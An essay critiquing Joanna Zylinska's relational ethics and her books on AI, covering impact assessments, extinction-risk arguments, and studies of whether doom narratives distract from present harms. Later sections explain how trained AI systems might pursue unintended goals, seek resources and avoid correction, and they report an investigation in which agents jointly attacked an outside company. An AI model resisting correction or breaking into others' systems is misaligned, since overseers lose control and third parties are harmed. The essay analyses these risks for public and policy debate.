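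If substrate-independence is false, Bostrom's argument fails, because simulated people would have no minds and we could not be among them. But Zylinska rejects the premise without showing that it is false. She even allows that high-level computation can run in different media and that life might one day have a body not based on carbon. Bostrom could also accept that minds need bodies and surroundings, and reply that a good enough simulation would include them. Zylinska does not try to show that a simulated body cannot do what a real one does, as she would need to do to refute him.

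Zylinska also complains that the theory flatters rich men who already see themselves as gods. She has some grounds for this, since Bostrom compares the simulators to gods. It may be a fair criticism of the theory's admirers, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic. She overlooks the first of the three statements, in which humanity dies out before anyone can become such a simulator.

### From being related to being responsible

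If everything exists through its relations, then the oil company, the farmer whose field has flooded and the barnacles on the rig are all entangled with the climate. We can't tell them apart by their relatedness alone, so we can't use it to work out who owes what to whom. *Minimal Ethics* gives the example of Exxon signing a deal with Russia in 2012 to invest up to 500 billion dollars in Arctic oil and gas, while campaigners were urging households to boil less water. Zylinska rightly finds this absurd. It is absurd because Exxon has far more power than a household, even though both are equally entangled with the climate.

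Zylinska noticed a similar gap in the political theorist Jane Bennett's work. *Vibrant Matter* (2010) suggests that people who attune themselves to the turbulence of the material world will behave more decently. Zylinska asks who has decided what "decent" means, and suspects that the idea appeals to affluent people who already like organic food. Her own readers can raise a similar objection, since someone who learns that other beings have always been part of them may feel besieged and have no sense of obligation. The nationalists she describes in 2018 want walls because they are acutely aware that outsiders affect them.

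In 2014 Zylinska says openly that she begins with "one minimal assumption", that people have a responsibility to engage with life. Responsibility is therefore a premise of her ethics and can't be proved from relationality. Relationality does remove one excuse for avoiding it, because someone who depends on distant people and other species can't claim that the fate of those others is none of their business.

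Eva Haifa Giraud raises a further objection in *What Comes after Entanglement?* (2019), where she warns against basing activism solely on relationality. Creating one set of relations shuts out others, so she calls for an "ethics of exclusion" that attends to the beings, practices and ways of life that lose out. A writer could, for example, describe with great sensitivity the ties between laboratory technicians and the dogs they experiment on, without ever raising the possibility of closing the laboratory.

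This objection is weaker against Barad than against looser claims that everything is connected. Bohr's plate already illustrates the point, since an experimenter who bolts it down can't measure momentum. Zylinska can give the same reply, because she calls the idea that everything is connected "banal" on its own and asks people to account for their cuts. She also treats violence as part of every relation and wants people to minimise it, and she quotes Haraway's warning that those who cause harm should never be left "in moral comfort". She takes from Chantal Mouffe the view that one group's rights can always endanger another's, so people can negotiate such conflicts but never abolish them.

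That answers perhaps half of Giraud's objection. Zylinska tells people to notice what they exclude, but she gives them no way to decide which exclusions are justified. She approvingly quotes the ecological theorist Timothy Morton's remark that in an ethical decision "you just do it and figure out why later". This is hard to reconcile with a demand for accountability, because a later explanation may come too late for whoever has lost out. People whom a cut may exclude need a chance to contest it beforehand, and she does not say how they would get one.

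## What the proposal asks of people who build AI

Zylinska's fullest book on AI, *AI Art* (Zylinska, 2020), is about what artists do with machine learning. Its advice is mostly for artists, critics and policymakers, and engineers appear in it chiefly as people she disagrees with. She has never written a guide for engineers. Some of her demands still apply to them directly, but others have to be restated before they make sense to them.

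### The demands of 2020

Zylinska calls her position "by no means technophobic". She argues that humans have lived through their tools since they first worked flint, so it makes little sense to set the human against the machine. In an interview about the book, she told Celis and Ortuzar (2021) that she did not want to persuade people that AI is bad and that they should simply be afraid.

Zylinska wants people who build AI to ask whose life a system improves, and "Who and what can't it see?" At a London exhibition in 2019, she typed "intelligence" into a Google installation that moved words around a screen according to their associations in human language. The word drifted for a while and then swerved towards "he". The system had learned this association from the way people write, so nobody had to intend it.

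She also objects to the "strangely unified 'we'" in stories about AI, which make all of humanity both culprit and victim. The hope of building AI whose goals match human goals has the same problem. She points out that humans have never aligned their goals with one another, even on the value of a life. Engineers can't avoid this problem, since somebody has to decide whose values a system will follow when people disagree.

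Zylinska asks mainly artists for "better stories" about AI. She starts from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to avoid harming humans, obey them, and protect itself, in that order of priority. She finds the laws mechanical and expects people to disrupt any such scheme through stupidity, malice or curiosity. But she admires Asimov for working out his ethics in fiction, and wants stories that go beyond "horror stories and fairy tales".

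Zylinska doesn't specify what would make a story better, but one possible measure is whether it moves people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mostly for advocacy and policy groups, argue, based on message tests, that extinction stories mobilise the public less than stories about jobs, relationships and mental health. That supports Zylinska's preference for nearer concerns, though a story can mobilise people and still be wrong.

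Zylinska prefers "old-school" regulation for many of the problems that companies discuss as "AI ethics". She writes that companies hire moral philosophers and advertise their values while trying to get round national laws, so that ethics becomes a "smokescreen". Regulation is the most practical demand in the book, and lawmakers would have to carry it out.

Zylinska proposes that AI should also stand for the "Anthropocene Imperative", a call to respond to the ecological crisis "while there is still time". She thinks Silicon Valley has failed to answer it, although rising seas threaten the headquarters of Google and Facebook. She also criticizes well-meaning art. *The Climate Clock*, by the Montreal studio ReImagine AI, counted down the years until the world warms by 1.5 degrees, then 14. Zylinska thinks such tidy numbers soothe people and suggest that "time is on our side". But a countdown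 could just as easily alarm them, and she offers no evidence of how viewers reacted.

### Where an impact assessment stops

Engineers can most easily act on the question of whom a system leaves out. Suppose, to use an example that is not Zylinska's, that a company has built a model to sort housing benefit applications and must report on its likely effects before a city starts using it. If the assessors look only at the model, they compare its mistakes across groups of applicants. They might find that it wrongly rejects people with irregular earnings, and recommend retraining it on more examples of them.

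If they widen the boundary, they also have to consider the workers who label those examples, perhaps abroad and for a few cents each, and the electricity and cooling water that the data centre uses. Retraining helps the applicants, but it also takes more labelling and more power, which places burdens on other people that the narrow assessment would have missed.

The wide boundary may not be the right one, because it includes quantities that are hard to measure, such as one model's share of the water used by a data centre that runs hundreds of models, and an assessment that tries to cover everything may never be finished. Either boundary is an agential cut, and under Zylinska's ethics the assessors must answer for it. They could at least state where they drew the boundary, explain why, and name the people it excludes. They could also let labellers and the data centre's neighbours challenge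 the boundary before the city signs the contract, though this goes further than anything Zylinska asks for.

In the acknowledgements of *AI Art*, Zylinska thanks the workers of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small tasks that software handles badly, such as labelling data. She credits them with the book's more critical direction.

### Working from inside

Zylinska has since changed her approach. In *After AI Art* (Zylinska, 2024), she says it is time to move on from the first wave of AI art and from criticism of it, including her own. Her 2020 book had compared that art to the mobile game Candy Crush, as a garish pastime that numbed people to the damage algorithms were doing elsewhere. She now says everyone lives in an "AI loop", a phrase from the artist Helena Sarin, in which people and machine-learning systems shape one another, so critics can't judge it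 from outside.

In her 2025 article "Bio-AI", Zylinska rejects both the celebration of AI as progress and the pure denunciation she finds more often among humanities scholars. She looks for possibilities, "even if minor", of doing things differently from within. One of her examples is the artist Anna Ridler, who took and labelled 10,000 photographs of tulips herself to train the model behind her video work *Mosaic Virus*. Ridler therefore knows where every picture came from and who labelled it. A company that trains on billions of images can't copy her method, but it could at least try to find out the same things about its own data.

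The article is mainly about huge screens on which AI-generated flowers and corals swirl around the audience. Zylinska calls their effect "data animism": viewers sense life in the moving images and feel more alive themselves. She wants to turn this feeling into an ethic, which has three parts:

1. Responsibility is one-sided, as in her earlier reading of Levinas, and people owe it even to others who resist being owned or fully known.
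2. People should treat data as part of a process that keeps changing and changes them too, rather than as a store of separate items. This part comes from Bergson.
3. As in her earlier ethics, people should negotiate between competing demands and keep the resulting harm as small as they can.

An engineer could use the third part when weighing the housing applicants against the labellers, although it includes no scale for doing so. The second part implies, though Zylinska doesn't say so, that an assessment made once, before launch, will go out of date as the system and its users change.

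At the start of the article, she lists "the threat of human extinction" among concerns she calls justifiable. The tone is different from 2020, but the change is smaller than it looks, because she does not say that machines out of human control would be the cause and still does not examine that scenario, which many AI researchers fear. Soon afterwards in the article, she writes that AI is already affecting the survival of species through its use of resources and data, and she contrasts this with a threat "in some dystopian, science-fictional future".

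### The case for extinction risk

That scenario does not require machines that hate people. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding results that score well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they cannot yet reliably tell what it has learned to aim at. The score only stands in for what they want, so the system may learn to pursue something else. While the system is weak, people can notice this and correct it.

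The danger of AI causing human extinction would be the same whether a billionaire or a feminist philosopher described it. A more capable system can plan further ahead, and almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, gains resources and avoids correction. If such systems became better than people at strategy, persuasion and hacking after companies and governments had come to rely on them, people might be unable to stop them. Humans could then die out as a side effect, much as other species have died out when people cleared forests for farmland.

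In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) disputes recent forecasts of this kind and traces them to an older argument with three steps: an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself; superintelligence; and lethal misalignment. The case above doesn't depend on the first step, because slow progress could also lead to systems that people can't control. Without an explosion, people would have more time, but the danger would remain.

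Zylinska's own ideas give her reasons to take the case seriously. She allows that AI might surpass human intelligence in a form that people don't recognise as intelligence, which would make it harder to supervise. Assessors who leave loss of control out of an impact assessment have also made a cut, and they must answer for it. Even the unified "we" accurately describes the victims here, since nobody would survive, though it misleads about who is responsible, because only a few companies build the most capable systems.

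### A familiar plot and a true forecast

Zylinska quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on building an "ultraintelligent machine". In 1998, he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". This reversal fits Zylinska's account of rescue and doom as two halves of one plot. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, supplies another example in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he describes the dangers of AI as a "rite of passage" and professes his faith in humanity's nobility. In his story, humanity is a single hero who goes through an ordeal and reaches adulthood.

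But Good also said he changed his mind because he thought international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. That is a claim about how states behave, and its truth doesn't depend on the Book of Revelation. The resemblance is still a reason to judge the claims of doom by their arguments rather than by how many people believe them, since people may be drawn to such stories whether or not they are true. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to those who would dismiss the subject, cites critics who think the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". The comparison may explain some of the enthusiasm, but it doesn't show a flaw in the reasoning about training and control.

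The charge of finalism fits Good, who compared humanity to lemmings and thought the outcome was settled, but not someone who estimates the probability of extinction and tries to lower it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Zylinska asks for much the same attitude to the future.

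### Whether extinction talk displaces other concerns

In 2020 Zylinska wrote that the direction and tone of AI research made it look like a "displacement activity", something researchers did instead of facing climate change. Her best evidence is a passage in the cosmologist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* that describes the founding meeting of the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The participants agreed that climate change, nuclear weapons and biotechnology deserved attention, but that their "first major goal" should be to make AI safety research mainstream. The passage shows how one group ranked its tasks, but not that its members would otherwise have worked on the climate.

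A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does now, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was, or how much it would matter.

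The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their rating of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for running many tests.

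One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. There was no such drop in the third and largest study, where participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

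This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias or lost jobs. Hoes said in a University of Zurich announcement that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The participants read a handful of headlines once, so the result may not hold for years of coverage. The researchers also did not measure where funders put their money or how scientists and legislators spend their time. Those could shift while public concern stayed the same, and Zylinska's charge was about researchers and investors. The article reports no result on climate change, the concern she thought they were avoiding.

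### Speculation in 2020 and evidence in 2026

Zylinska wrote in 2020 that any exploration of AI's threat to humanity was "mainly speculation at this point", partly because nobody had yet built artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of task. She accepted that intelligent machines might one day threaten the species, but urged restraint in the meantime, citing the computer scientist Andrew Ng. He said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

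She also relied on Tegmark, but her book contradicts itself by criticising him for complacency in chapter 2 and for misplaced alarm in chapter 3. In chapter 2, she reports him as claiming that worrying now would get in the way of research, and that engineers will have found a solution by the time general AI arrives. In chapter 3, she quotes his account of the founding meeting and his remark that many experts expect AI to have a greater impact than climate change "within decades". She appears to have attributed to Tegmark the views of sceptics he was describing, since someone who held those views is unlikely to have helped found an institute to promote safety research.

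The word "speculation" no longer fits part of the argument. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together during a test to attack an outside company. This was very far from extinction, but it confirms the early steps of the case, because capable systems pursued an aim their developers had not intended and broke into other people's computers to do so. The later steps, in which people lose control for good, still rest on inference.

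Anthropic's response is also hard to describe as a plan of escape. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft, with compulsory technical testing. In November he proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and control over the general pace of development. He opposes a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

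Zylinska asked for regulation in 2020, so these proposals are closer to her position than her picture of Silicon Valley would suggest. In May 2026 she described the futurist projects of its leaders as "an attempt to save themselves alone". That description fits the pursuit of immortality but not a request for inspectors.

Zylinska's distrust of corporate ethics is still relevant. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replied to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September by asking who should set the pace and whether the industry should police itself. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow down. A law that let outside inspectors act against a company's wishes would answer part of this objection. The 14-day wait does not, because Anthropic can change it at any time until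 a law requires it.
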